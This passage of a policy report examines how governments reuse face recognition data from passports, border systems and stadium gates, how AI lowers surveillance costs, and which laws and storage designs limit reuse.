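British police usually search for a suspect's face among the custody photographs they take of people they arrest. They have also asked the Home Office to search the pictures people submitted for passports and visas. In August 2025 the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International reported, using figures they had obtained under freedom of information law, that searches of passport photographs rose from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023, and searches of immigration photographs rose from 16 in 2023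 to 102 in 2024. The groups estimated that the two collections held about 150 million pictures in total.

A few hundred searches a year is very little for a national police service, which suggests that officers turn to these collections only when others have failed. If a murder suspect has never been arrested, a passport photograph may be the only named picture of him that the state holds. But each search covers tens of millions of people whom nobody suspects, and no statute specifically sets out when police may run one, so they rely on their general powers to investigate crime. The number is therefore low because of official restraint, which ministers can relax. In 2023 the policing minister, Chris Philp, said he wanted officers to be able to search passport and custody photographs together.

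The European Union's Eurodac database began in 2003 as a collection of asylum seekers' fingerprints, so that governments could tell where a person had first applied for asylum. In 2013 the EU passed a regulation that let police search it for suspects in terrorism and other serious crime, starting in 2015. Legislators debated the change in public and attached conditions to it, but the people already in the database had given their fingerprints under the earlier rules, and most could not have refused.

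### Brazilian stadiums and the police

Of these cases, Brazil has come closest to turning a ticket gate into a police tool. In 2023, the São Paulo club Palmeiras introduced entry by facial recognition at its stadium, Allianz Parque. Under an agreement with the state's public security department, officials compare ticket holders' details with outstanding arrest warrants, and officers wait for wanted people at the gate. The authorities have reported more than a hundred arrests. Also in 2023, the federal government and the national football confederation signed an agreement to run similar checks on ticket buyers nationwide.

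The police reused the club's record of who would attend and the gate that confirms each person's arrival. They can search by name and identity number because the club has already linked each face to a legal identity. Face entry makes the check reliable because a wanted person can't get in on someone else's ticket.

This is only partly function creep, because the General Sports Law that requires biometric entry also provides for crowd monitoring. Brazil's data protection law largely exempts processing for public security, so most of the limits come from the agreements. The data protection authority opened an inspection of 23 clubs' systems in 2025.

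Police have also run their own cameras inside stadiums. In April 2024, officers in Aracaju, in the north-eastern state of Sergipe, took a young man, João Antônio Trindade Bastos, out of the crowd at a state championship final because their facial recognition system had mistaken him for a wanted person. He described the experience publicly, and the governor suspended police use of the technology. Relying on an embarrassing public mistake to prompt a suspension is a less dependable safeguard than having a rule.

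### Where reuse failed or stopped

In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down the main parts of a law that would have created a database of identity card photographs and fingerprints and let police identify people from it. In 2016 the government set up a database with similar coverage by decree, but the decree excluded any function for searching by face or fingerprint. Officials can therefore use a name to find a person's picture, but can't use a picture alone to find the name. A later government could amend the decree, but it would have to do so openly and would probably face the same constitutional objection.

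In March 2014, India's Supreme Court blocked a police search of Aadhaar. Investigators of a rape in Goa had wanted the agency that runs Aadhaar to compare crime-scene fingerprints with its whole database, and a lower court had ordered it to help. The Supreme Court forbade the agency to hand over anyone's biometrics without their written consent. Parliament later passed the Aadhaar Act, which bans sharing "core biometric information", but that term excludes photographs, so faces have weaker protection.

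In 2004, Vermont's legislature barred the state's motor vehicles department from using biometrics to identify people. The department nevertheless began running face recognition on driving licence photographs in 2012, and searched them for police and federal agencies. After the American Civil Liberties Union exposed this in 2017, the governor suspended the programme and the attorney general concluded that it broke the law. The ban had not prevented the searches, but it gave officials a clear reason to stop them once they were exposed.

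American courts also restrained the reuse of other identity records while Mobile Fortify was spreading. In June 2026, a federal judge blocked the use of a revamped federal database to check voters' citizenship because it could wrongly remove people from the electoral roll, according to the Associated Press' *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026). The ruling shows that a court can stop this kind of reuse, but the database does not involve face recognition, so the ruling does not show that a court will stop Mobile Fortify.

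### What the cases share

| Case | What the authorities reused | Time from first use to reuse | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Mobile Fortify | Travellers' photographs and the matching service | About 8 years | Existing immigration statutes |
| Moscow | Security cameras and their software | About 2 years | Broad laws on policing and personal data |
| Britain | Passport and immigration photographs | About 14 years after the first passports with chips | General police powers |
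| EU, Eurodac | Asylum seekers' fingerprints | About 12 years | A new regulation |
| São Paulo | Ticket holders' details and the entry gates | About a year or less | An agreement between the club and the state |

In most of these cases, officials acted under powers they already had or could grant by agreement. Only the EU passed a new law for the purpose. Officials did not have to ask the people in the gallery again or collect new data, the step that slowed Europe's border system so badly in 2026. The intervals before reuse also matter for judging newer systems. Major League Baseball opened its first face lanes in 2023, so its record of using the data only for entry is still shorter than the time ICE or the British police took to find a new use for photographs.

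The cases differ in how close they come to mass surveillance. Moscow's cameras check everyone who passes. British police start with a suspect and search everybody's photographs for a match. An ICE officer can pick someone on the street and run a search without any evidence against them.

Governments held or controlled nearly all the data that the authorities reused, and people had mostly been required to supply it. The main exceptions are the PreCheck and Global Entry photographs, which citizens gave in exchange for shorter queues, and the Brazilian ticket data, which a private club held because the law required it to identify its fans. None of the cases involves police searching templates stored on people's own phones or a gallery that a private company had built from volunteers, such as baseball's, so the cases are strong evidence about state photograph collections but much weaker evidence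 about optional face tickets.

These cases also can't show how often reuse happens, because they were chosen for involving reuse. Ten known cases would mean a rate of 50% if there were 20 comparable systems, and 0.5% if there were 2,000. A system used only as promised rarely leads to a lawsuit or a leaked email, so it seldom appears in such a list, which makes reuse look more common than it is. Secret reuse is also missing, which has the opposite effect. Reporters needed leaks and information requests to uncover the American and British searches.

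A better method is to take every system of one type and count how many have been used for surveillance. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a Georgetown Law study by Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle, came close to this for American driving licences. It found that at least 26 of the 50 states let police run or request face searches of licence photographs, exposing about 117 million adults to such searches. Reuse of licence photographs was therefore common, although the study counted states that permitted searches, and some of them may have run very few. Licence photographs are also unusually attractive to police because a state agency holds them permanently, with names and addresses, for most of the adult population. The rate for stadium or shop galleries could be far lower, and estimating it would require a similar count of the venues that run them.

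## What does advanced AI add to surveillance, and does it need these systems?

Using a gallery of licence photographs for mass surveillance also requires sensors to capture people, software to match them with the gallery, links from a match to other records, and labour to monitor and interpret the results. Everyday face recognition supplies some of these inputs, and AI makes others cheaper.

| Input | What everyday systems supply | What AI changes |
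|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras at gates, tills and border posts, placed to get a clear view of each face | Software gets more out of poor pictures, so ordinary street cameras become more useful |
| A gallery with names | Border and identity systems hold very large ones, venues small ones and phones none | Software can collect named pictures from the internet |
| Matching | Working search services, such as the one US border officers run for airlines | Little, since matching was already cheap |
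| Links to other records | Tickets, payments, bookings and identity numbers | Language models can connect records that share no common format |
| Labour | Staff who deal with failed matches | Software can watch footage, read files and write summaries |

Labour used to be the scarcest input to surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full-time in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants. People recorded by a camera keep much of their obscurity when nobody has time to look through the recordings.

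In April 2019, the *New York Times* showed that matching faces in public footage could cost as little as about $60. Its journalists collected photographs of people who worked near Bryant Park in Manhattan, mostly from employers' websites, and ran nine hours of footage from public cameras through Amazon's commercial face recognition service. The software detected 2,750 faces, counting repeats, and suggested several identifications, including a professor at a nearby optometry college. Newer AI can take over the work the journalists had to do themselves, which was choosing the place, collecting the photographs and checking the suggested identifications.

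### Recognition at a distance

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funds work on identifying people from drones and from up to a kilometre away. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt et al., 2025) describes FarSight, a system from this programme. FarSight tracks each person through a video, corrects the blur caused by moving air, and computes separate templates for the face, body shape and gait (how someone walks). It then combines the scores for all three, giving more weight to whichever trait the camera captured best.

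In a 2025 NIST test, FarSight missed 32% of the people it should have found, at a threshold that allowed false matches in 1% of searches. Two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. FarSight's result is a large improvement, but the leading algorithms miss fewer than 1% of people in good photographs at a stricter threshold, and the galleries in this test drew on only about 1,100 people.

Without a usable view of the face, FarSight missed the right person in 69% of cases in its developers' own tests. The right person was still among its 20 closest matches in 91% of cases, up from 62% for the version the team presented in 2024. An investigator with other clues could use that shortlist, but nobody could safely make an arrest based on it. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes identifying people from aerial footage as very challenging even for humans.

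### Searching video by description

Police can follow someone from camera to camera without the person's face or name. In August 2025, Flock Safety, an American company best known for its number-plate cameras, announced a search tool that accepts plain-language queries. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that the tool finds a few dozen relevant images in seconds. Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, advertises the search as working "without facial recognition".

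Police already use this tool. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, such as "person on skateboard". Some covered hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned the person's race or signs of political affiliation. Clothes could be enough to follow someone for an afternoon, such as from a protest to a parked car, though they are a poor identifier over a week because people change them. Police can then get a name from the car's number plate. Thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search Flock's vehicle data, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune reported in August that the company was changing its platform after documented abuses by officers. Police credit the network with helping to find missing people and violent suspects.

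Research systems can answer more complicated questions. A detective might supply a picture of a man and ask when he joined a fight. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such questions, built at the chipmaker Qualcomm. The system cuts footage into short clips of individual people and indexes them, then retrieves the likeliest clips and passes them to a model that answers in words. It took 2.6 seconds per question and got 66% of 1,041 multiple-choice questions right. It was much worse at locating the evidence in the video. The time spans it returned overlapped the correct ones by only 13.6% on average. The test videos averaged six minutes, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would search days of footage from a whole city.

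Software can also decide which footage a person should watch. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) took one frame per second from 950 crime videos and asked four AI models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the frame showed a fight. The most reliable model cut review time by more than 85%, but it flagged something in just over 66% of the videos, although every video came from a crime category. Current models would probably do better, because the four tested were small and two dated from 2023.

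### Agents that assemble a profile

Investigators spend much of their time connecting records that nobody designed to fit together. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent received a summary of each user's posts, searched the web, compared candidates and either named someone or declined to.

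The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, since people who publish their LinkedIn page have made little effort to hide. They also tested the agent on 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews published by the AI company Anthropic, where one of the researchers works. As far as the researchers could verify, it named nine correctly and two wrongly.

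Lermen and colleagues argue that the models' main contribution is lower cost rather than greater skill, because they use the same clues a good investigator would. They conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. Their evidence doesn't establish this for people who post little. But the agent in this test had to discover a name, and its task would be easier if a successful face match had already supplied one.

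### How ICE is joining its data

A leaked ICE document shows how much of this linking of records investigators used to do by hand. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* describes the 12-page list from May 2024, which names 115 systems and services. They include Clearview AI, number plate readers, a tool that finds the mobile phones present in a chosen area, and a database of more than a billion airline travel records. An investigator could go from a phone number to an address, from the address to a car, and from the car to the places where cameras had recorded it. But there was no master database. Many systems required separate accounts or permission, and ICE allowed Clearview searches only in specific circumstances.

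ICE has since been making it easier to work across systems. In April 2025 it expanded its contract with Palantir, initially for $30 million, to build ImmigrationOS. According to Migration Information Source's *Seeking to Ramp Up Deportations*, the software is meant to use AI to search immigration and criminal records for people ICE can deport. Biometric Update reports that it shares data with ICE's existing case management system. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, uses generative AI to extract information from documents such as warrants. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS exempted ELITE from stricter risk checks because it produces only address data, which the department does not consider a principal basis for decisions about people.

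Officials say the joined records have led to more arrests. In FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026), Matthew Elliston of ICE puts the success rate of the Palantir targeting system at 80%, against about 30% for the system it replaced. He counts a visit as a success if agents leave with anyone in handcuffs, even if that is not the person they came for. The comparison comes from an agency that uses the system and is satisfied with it, and it does not separate the effect of AI from that of better data.

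By October 2026, ICE was building a common data and AI layer across its enforcement systems and had 12 AI applications in use, according to Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026). MuleSoft software links the records of ICE's investigators and deportation officers with other agency data. ICE also still buys outside services, and in September it gave Thomson Reuters a disputed surveillance contract, according to Wilkinson's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026).

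Other parts are still plans. STELLA, a platform that would give ICE's developers secure access to language models, had no final design in September, according to Wilkinson's *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (2026). Officials expect an agency-wide data-sharing platform within five years, according to GovCIO's *ICE Targets Interoperable Data Platform Within Five Years*. ICE's chief information officer said in May that the agency made little use of AI agents and did not plan to. But it had signed a small contract with a company that advertises agents for locating people, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement*.

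Combining records also spreads their errors. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government added immigration files to a crime database that police across the country search. The Department of Homeland Security could not confirm any violation for 42% of the immigration matches between 2002 and 2004, according to Migration Information Source.

### One search across Homeland Security

DHS also wants one piece of biometric software for all its main agencies, including CBP, ICE, the TSA and the Secret Service. Its request to industry, described in Biometric Update's *DHS signals major expansion of biometric matching infrastructure*, is for software that would compare faces, fingerprints, irises and, in some cases, voices. It would handle one-to-one checks and one-to-many searches, with watchlists and adjustable thresholds, so the same product could serve an airport check and an ICE investigation.

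The draft requires a log of every match and data export, and bars the supplier from training its algorithms on government data without written permission. A log makes misuse easier to find afterwards, but it doesn't determine who may search which gallery.

The request asked for information and did not commit DHS to buying anything. In February 2026, WIRED questioned how workable the plan was, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. One obstacle is that DHS would probably have to compute new templates from its stored photographs to suit the new software. DHS also has a poor record with such projects. Biometric Update reports that the replacement for the IDENT database was due to begin operating in September 2026, seven years late. Congress gave the office in charge $271 million for 2026, but Biometric Update reports that DHS must submit a detailed plan before moving the office's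 biometric functions elsewhere.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department

In February 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed publicly about whether an AI company may forbid government customers from using its models for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's contract prohibited that use, along with fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides had been negotiating for months, according to Fortune (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company remove both restrictions, as ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports.

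The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, asked for permission to use Anthropic's model "for all lawful purposes". Zeale (2026) quotes him as giving the company until 27 February to agree, or the department would end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply chain risk. DW (2026) reports that officials also threatened to compel the company under a Cold War law. Emil Michael, an under-secretary, argued that the department would never engage in mass domestic surveillance because it was already unlawful.

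Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but contends that some domestic mass surveillance is legal because the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

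The two sides seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. If the term covers only what the law already forbids, Anthropic's restriction ruled out nothing the department could lawfully do. But permission for all lawful purposes would allow mass surveillance if the term includes combining data that agencies may lawfully buy. ICE, for example, has already bought airline and phone location data.

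The department's demand also raises the question of who should decide. Elected officials and courts answer to the public in a way that a supplier does not. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department and claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic would sell. He also offered to help the department move to another provider. A supplier's restriction is limited in this way because an agency can switch to a company with looser terms.

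### What a city would pay

Suppose a city wants people to watch all 10,000 of its cameras around the clock. If each viewer can follow ten screens and works 1,800 hours a year, it takes almost five viewers to cover ten screens, and the city needs 4,867 in total. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost $243 million a year.

Skilled analysts cost more. ICE plans to hire about 142 contract analysts for more than $100 million, from early 2027 to February 2032, as Manríquez (2026) reports in *ICE Is Building a Spy Shop. Here’s the Blueprint*. That is at least $141,000 per analyst per year. At that price, the city would pay about $685 million. The hiring plan also suggests that ICE still expects to need human analysts.

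The machine cost can be estimated from FarSight's speed, which Liu and colleagues measured at seven frames a second on one graphics processor. At one frame per second from each camera, the rate Cavasin and colleagues used, one processor can serve seven cameras. This estimate assumes that a processor costs $1 an hour to run.

| Method | What the city needs | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| People watching ten screens each | 4,867 viewers at $50,000 | $243 million |
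| Software, one frame per second | 1,429 processors | $12.5 million |
| Software, 15 frames per second | 21,429 processors | $188 million |

The assumed price of a processor is less important than it may seem, because even the slower software costs less than human viewers until that price reaches about $19 an hour. The frame rate has a large effect on the comparison. One frame per second is enough to look for faces and clothes, but analysing how people walk takes more, and at 15 frames per second the software's cost advantage over human viewers nearly disappears.

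People must also check the alerts. The cameras would produce 864 million frames a day, so if the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would face 86,400 false alerts daily. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take 146 people and add about $7 million a year. If the software wrongly flagged one frame in 1,000, checking would add $73 million, several times the cost of the computing, so accuracy affects the budget more than hardware prices do.

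The cost gap is larger for profiles. Lermen and colleagues paid $4 for each of their most expensive attempts. At that price, running an agent once for each of a million residents would cost $4 million. If an analyst at ICE's hourly price needed three hours per person, the same work would cost about $235 million. Many of the agent's attempts would fail or name the wrong person, especially for residents who have written little online.

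These figures show that AI can let cities afford a level of surveillance that they would not otherwise have bought. They don't represent actual savings, because no city would hire 5,000 people to watch screens.

### What everyday systems add to existing collections

A government that can afford this may not need the facial recognition systems at stadium gates. The American government already has 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg. Migration Information Source reports that ICE has used facial recognition to search driving licence photographs in several states and that, by one estimate, it could find the addresses of three in four American adults in 2022. Streets already have cameras, as Hartzog pointed out in a 2019 article excerpted by Stanford CIS.

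Clearview AI shows that a private company can build a gallery without anyone enrolling. It had about three billion pictures in 2020 and later advertised more than 50 billion. ICE has a contract with the company, according to Axios' *ICE windfall from Trump megabill fuels surveillance juggernaut* (2025). By comparison, the 35,000 fans who enrolled with the Cleveland Browns would add about 0.003% to the number of face images the federal government holds, and many of them are probably in its databases already.

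Everyday systems can still contribute recent images that these collections lack. A passport photograph may be ten years old, but border systems take a new one on each trip. This helps most with people who enrolled as children, because their faces have changed.

These systems also provide fixed checkpoints. At a gate, people pass one at a time, close to a camera and facing it, which avoids most of the errors that FarSight still makes at a distance. The gate records when and where each person appeared. It could also record named people walking. Gait recognition needs such recordings to identify people by their walk, and passport offices don't hold them. Baseball's face lanes film fans in motion, although MLB promises to delete the footage. As recognition at a distance improves, operators will rely less on checkpoints for a good view of a face, but checkpoints could help them build collections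 of gait recordings.

Verified names are also valuable, because a picture from the internet may lead only to a pseudonym or to someone else's page. Border officers check faces against passports, and some venues require an identity document at enrolment.

The infrastructure argument is strongest where systems are already connected. ICE did not need to build a search engine for Mobile Fortify, because CBP already had a matching service for travellers that was connected to the photographs. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* describes a coalition of campaign groups that argue identity checks have in this way become part of a wider surveillance system. The evidence supports their claim for the border, but not for ticketing.

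Trained staff are harder to assess. Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that important identity decisions still often depend on examiners who can interpret imperfect images and tell similar candidates apart. Agencies with large border systems employ such examiners. DHS hopes to move face checks from phones to smart glasses, according to Biometric Update's *ICE smart glasses plan points to broader DHS push*. Officers used to acting on a match at a counter might adapt quickly to doing so in the street, but nobody appears to have measured this.

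How much these additions matter depends on what the searcher already has. The American government gains little from a stadium's gallery. A government could gain much more if it has no central photograph collection, or has one that the law forbids it to search by face, as French law does for identity cards. So could a private company, which has no access to passport photographs.

### Which comes first, the market or the surveillance?

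Research on China suggests that governments that want face surveillance buy it directly. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared reports of protests across China with local authorities' purchases of face recognition, and found that authorities bought more after unrest in their area. They also found that good weather, which usually brings more people out to protest, had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. This suggests that the equipment suppressed protest.

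The companies that won these contracts then developed more software for both commercial customers and the state, and became more likely to export. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman examined one reason in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). They compared face recognition firms whose police contracts were in places with many surveillance cameras to firms whose contracts were in places with few. The firms with access to more footage went on to produce substantially more commercial software. Here surveillance helped build everyday products, the reverse of what the infrastructure argument describes.

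The studies cover one authoritarian state, and reports of unrest may miss protests that censors concealed. The studies also don't rule out that commercial sales influenced what the police could buy. A company can use one algorithm for both markets. NEC supplies the technology for baseball's face lanes, and Biometric Update describes Mobile Fortify as NEC-powered. A ballpark contract therefore brings revenue to a supplier of immigration enforcement, even if no fan's picture leaves the league and the fans' templates are deleted. That revenue is probably small for a company of NEC's size, with government customers in many countries.

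## Which rules and designs limit reuse?

In most of the documented cases of reuse, officials already held the photographs and had, or could easily get, the authority to search them. A limit on reuse has to restrict either the photographs they hold or their authority to search them. It can apply when an operator collects, stores, searches or shares faces, or adopts a new purpose for them. Early limits are generally harder to undo, since no later decision can bring back data that nobody collected. They also block more useful searches along with the harmful ones.

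### Collection

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates enrolment. Before a private organisation computes a person's template, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a mother sue the theme park company Six Flags, which had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, without having to show that this had harmed him. By contrast, many privacy claims in the federal courts fail for lack of a concrete harm.

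The damages are large enough to change behaviour. A club that enrolled 35,000 fans without a release could owe $35 million at the lower rate. In 2023 the court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, so the club would have owed $350 million after ten games. The legislature reversed that in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery, and confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for a release.

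A fan can therefore waive the protection in an app, with no more thought than she gives any other request. The Act also exempts government agencies and contractors working for the state or a local authority. It does not restrict an immigration officer scanning faces outside a Chicago ballpark, though it can stop the ballpark itself from enrolling people without asking.

Since 2021, Portland, Oregon, has barred private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, whether or not people consent, with exceptions such as unlocking one's own phone. San Francisco's 2019 ban covers only the city's own departments, so its baseball club could open face-recognition entry lanes at two gates while the city's police could not use the technology.

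Bans can also be short-lived. In July 2021, Virginia began requiring local police to get the legislature's permission to use facial recognition, and a year later it replaced that rule with a looser one. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022. Both were loosened within about two years, although Hartzog and Selinger expect a ban to hold up better than rules that depend on what people find reasonable.

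Under China's measures on face recognition, in force since June 2025, a business may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would work, and must offer a reasonable alternative to anyone who refuses, unless state rules provide otherwise. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. The measures also encourage businesses to verify people through the national population database and the state's online identity service, so that they collect fewer faces themselves. This reduces the number of private galleries and makes the state's more important.

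### Storage

The most detailed official comparison of storage designs is *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. France's regulator had requested the opinion on airports and airlines that use facial recognition to identify passengers at security, bag drop, boarding and lounges.

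| Where the template is | Who can unlock it | Type of match | Typical storage period | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's phone, or in a printed code | The airport, once the passenger presents it | One-to-one | As long as the passenger keeps it | Acceptable in principle |
| In an airport database | Nobody without the passenger's own key | One-to-one | Perhaps a year after the last flight | Acceptable in principle, if the airport can justify the period |
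| In an airport database | The airport | One-to-many | 48 hours | Unacceptable |
| In an airline's cloud | The airline or its contractor | One-to-many | As long as the customer has an account | Unacceptable |

In the phone design, the airport checks the passenger's identity once, puts a template on her phone and keeps nothing. At a checkpoint, she shows a QR code containing the encrypted template. A machine decrypts it, takes her picture, compares the two and deletes both. In the second design, the phone holds a key instead, and the machine fetches her encrypted template from a database. Anyone who copied that database would still need the key from each passenger's phone.

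The EDPB's verdict on the 48-hour gallery is more surprising. It accepted that such a short period significantly reduces the risk from a data breach, but did not treat this as decisive, because the operator can change the period. It also thought complete centralisation made other uses of the data more likely. It weighed these risks against a "relatively minor" benefit, a slight gain in speed and convenience that passengers could mostly get from the phone design or from showing their documents.

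The opinion rejects this gallery even if passengers keep the permanent copy on their phones and send it in before each flight. India's Digi Yatra works in much the same way, so European regulators would probably object to it even if it is voluntary. Italy's regulator provisionally halted face boarding at Milan's Linate airport in September 2025 over central storage.

The retention period worried the EDPB because it affects how many templates an airport holds. If 100,000 different passengers enrol every day and the airport deletes their templates after 48 hours, it holds about 200,000 at any time. If somebody changes the setting to one year, it will hold 36.5 million a year later, without a new camera or a new request to any passenger. The phone design has no such setting, so somebody would have to rewrite the checkpoint software to keep the pictures and add storage for them. The EDPB also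 wants the checkpoint machines cut off from the network while they operate, which would make it harder to change them unnoticed.

A promise to delete has other weaknesses. The operator has to keep it every time, in every backup and at every contractor, and an investigation or lawsuit can require the operator to stop deleting. Outsiders can't easily check that no copy survives. In 2019, a subcontractor copied 184,000 travellers' images to its own network even though CBP had rules for its partners. An airport that never held the templates doesn't have to keep such a promise.

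A future government could still order airports to save the checkpoint pictures, make app developers upload the templates, or require central enrolment, but those orders would affect only people who used the system afterwards. A permanent gallery would let a new government search everyone who enrolled under the old rules, while a 48-hour gallery would expose only two days of passengers to a sudden change of policy. No airport design protects the passport photographs that the state already has.

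China's measures also require operators to keep face data inside the recognition device and not send it over the internet, unless the person separately consents or another law allows it. But the device is usually the operator's own gate, so the operator can still search the data stored there.

The EDPB's opinion covers only airports and airlines, and excludes border control and policing. But parts of its reasoning would also count against facial recognition at stadiums. The EDPB noted that consent would not be valid if people were given incentives to enroll, and the Tampa Bay Rays gave fans two free tickets for enrolling. The EDPB also thought that checking passengers' faces collects more data than necessary where nobody currently checks their identity documents, and most stadiums have always admitted ticket holders without checking their identity.

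### Search

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, limits what police may do with cameras and galleries that already exist. Since February 2025 it has banned them from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
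- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law. A court or independent authority must then approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may look only for specifically targeted individuals, so a watchlist of around 9,000 people, like the one at the British coronation, would be hard to justify.

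The Act is more lenient towards retrospective searches. Police need approval within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect from objective facts, which accounts for much of ordinary police use. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the ban on live identification in place.

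Much of everyday face recognition falls outside that ban. The ban applies to law enforcement, so a football club that scans its crowd is covered by data protection law instead. It also excludes one-to-one verification, border control areas and national security. AI components of the EU's large border databases, including the Entry/Exit System, have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act. The Act does prohibit anyone, including companies and police, from building or expanding a face recognition database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI built its own.

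The line between live and retrospective searches is also a weak point. In 2025 Hungary extended police face recognition to petty offences, including attendance at a banned assembly such as that year's Pride march. Officers who photograph a crowd and search the pictures later may avoid the ban on live identification while learning much the same about who was there.

Some American states limit searches too. A 2021 Maine law generally allows officials to use face recognition only to investigate serious crimes and only with probable cause, and it bars arrests based on a match alone. But a state can't direct federal officers, so the law didn't apply to the immigration teams who went to Maine in January 2026.

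### Sharing

Illinois bars private organisations from selling or profiting from biometric data. They may disclose it only with the person's consent, to complete a transaction that person requested, or where a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. Police can still get a club's gallery, but they generally have to make a formal demand that a judge can examine.

Rules on sharing data can fail to cover sharing results. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that police officers in San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own city forbade. This did not involve sharing a gallery. In 2025 the newspaper found that a private network of more than 200 cameras in New Orleans had been sending police officers live alerts about people on a watchlist. The city's rules allowed police to search for suspects in violent crimes but not to track people in this way. The restriction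 was easy to get around because the officers did not run the cameras.

Sharing within a government may not count as disclosure. The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies may do with personal records, but lets an agency's staff see them if their work requires it. DHS treats its branches as one agency for this purpose, which makes it easier for ICE to use photographs that CBP collected. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it leaves out most foreign visitors.

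### A later change of purpose

European data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for a stated purpose and forbids later uses incompatible with it. This stops a club from reusing the face images it collected for ticketing for an incompatible purpose. The law limits the state much less, because legislators can authorise new uses to fight crime, as the EU did with asylum seekers' fingerprints.

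No statute safeguards British passport photographs. The Passport Office keeps them for 80 years under the royal prerogative, powers that ministers exercise without a vote in Parliament. The Home Office (2025) explained in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* that its staff run a face search for police only if they are satisfied that less intrusive methods have failed, the search is likely to work and the intrusion is proportionate. Searches are permitted only for serious crime, national security and protecting life.

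These conditions are sensible, but they are set by policy. The Home Office (2024) explained in a letter that going further would need "significant policy work and likely further consultation". The consultation opened in December 2025. In it, the government asked when police should be able to search passport and immigration photographs by face, suggested that the systems could be set up to allow this, and listed possible safeguards, such as approval by an independent body. The government followed the procedure it had described, which let the people in the photographs comment but gave them no veto.

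### Britain's new framework

The consultation ran until 12 February 2026 and covered much more than passports. Its case for a new law was that the existing law was hard to find. A resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and several local ones to understand why police are allowed to scan faces on the high street.

The Home Office proposed rules only for law enforcement, leaving shops and nightclubs under data protection law. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, argued for consistent standards in public spaces, whoever runs the camera. Big Brother Watch (2026) complained that the technology had spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation. The objection is strong because a shopper can be on a private watchlist without any contact with the police. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner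 disagreed and recommended against extending the codes of practice for England and Wales to retail.

The government announced its decision on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute covering police and other public bodies, with a new independent regulator. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the regulator will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, police may use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present, and businesses will get a separate legal code.

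That code partly answers the objection about shops. But EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes it as covering businesses that use the technology to prevent or detect crime. A stadium that uses facial recognition only to admit ticket holders would seem to fall outside the code until it loaded a watchlist, and by then it would already have the cameras and the gallery of faces.

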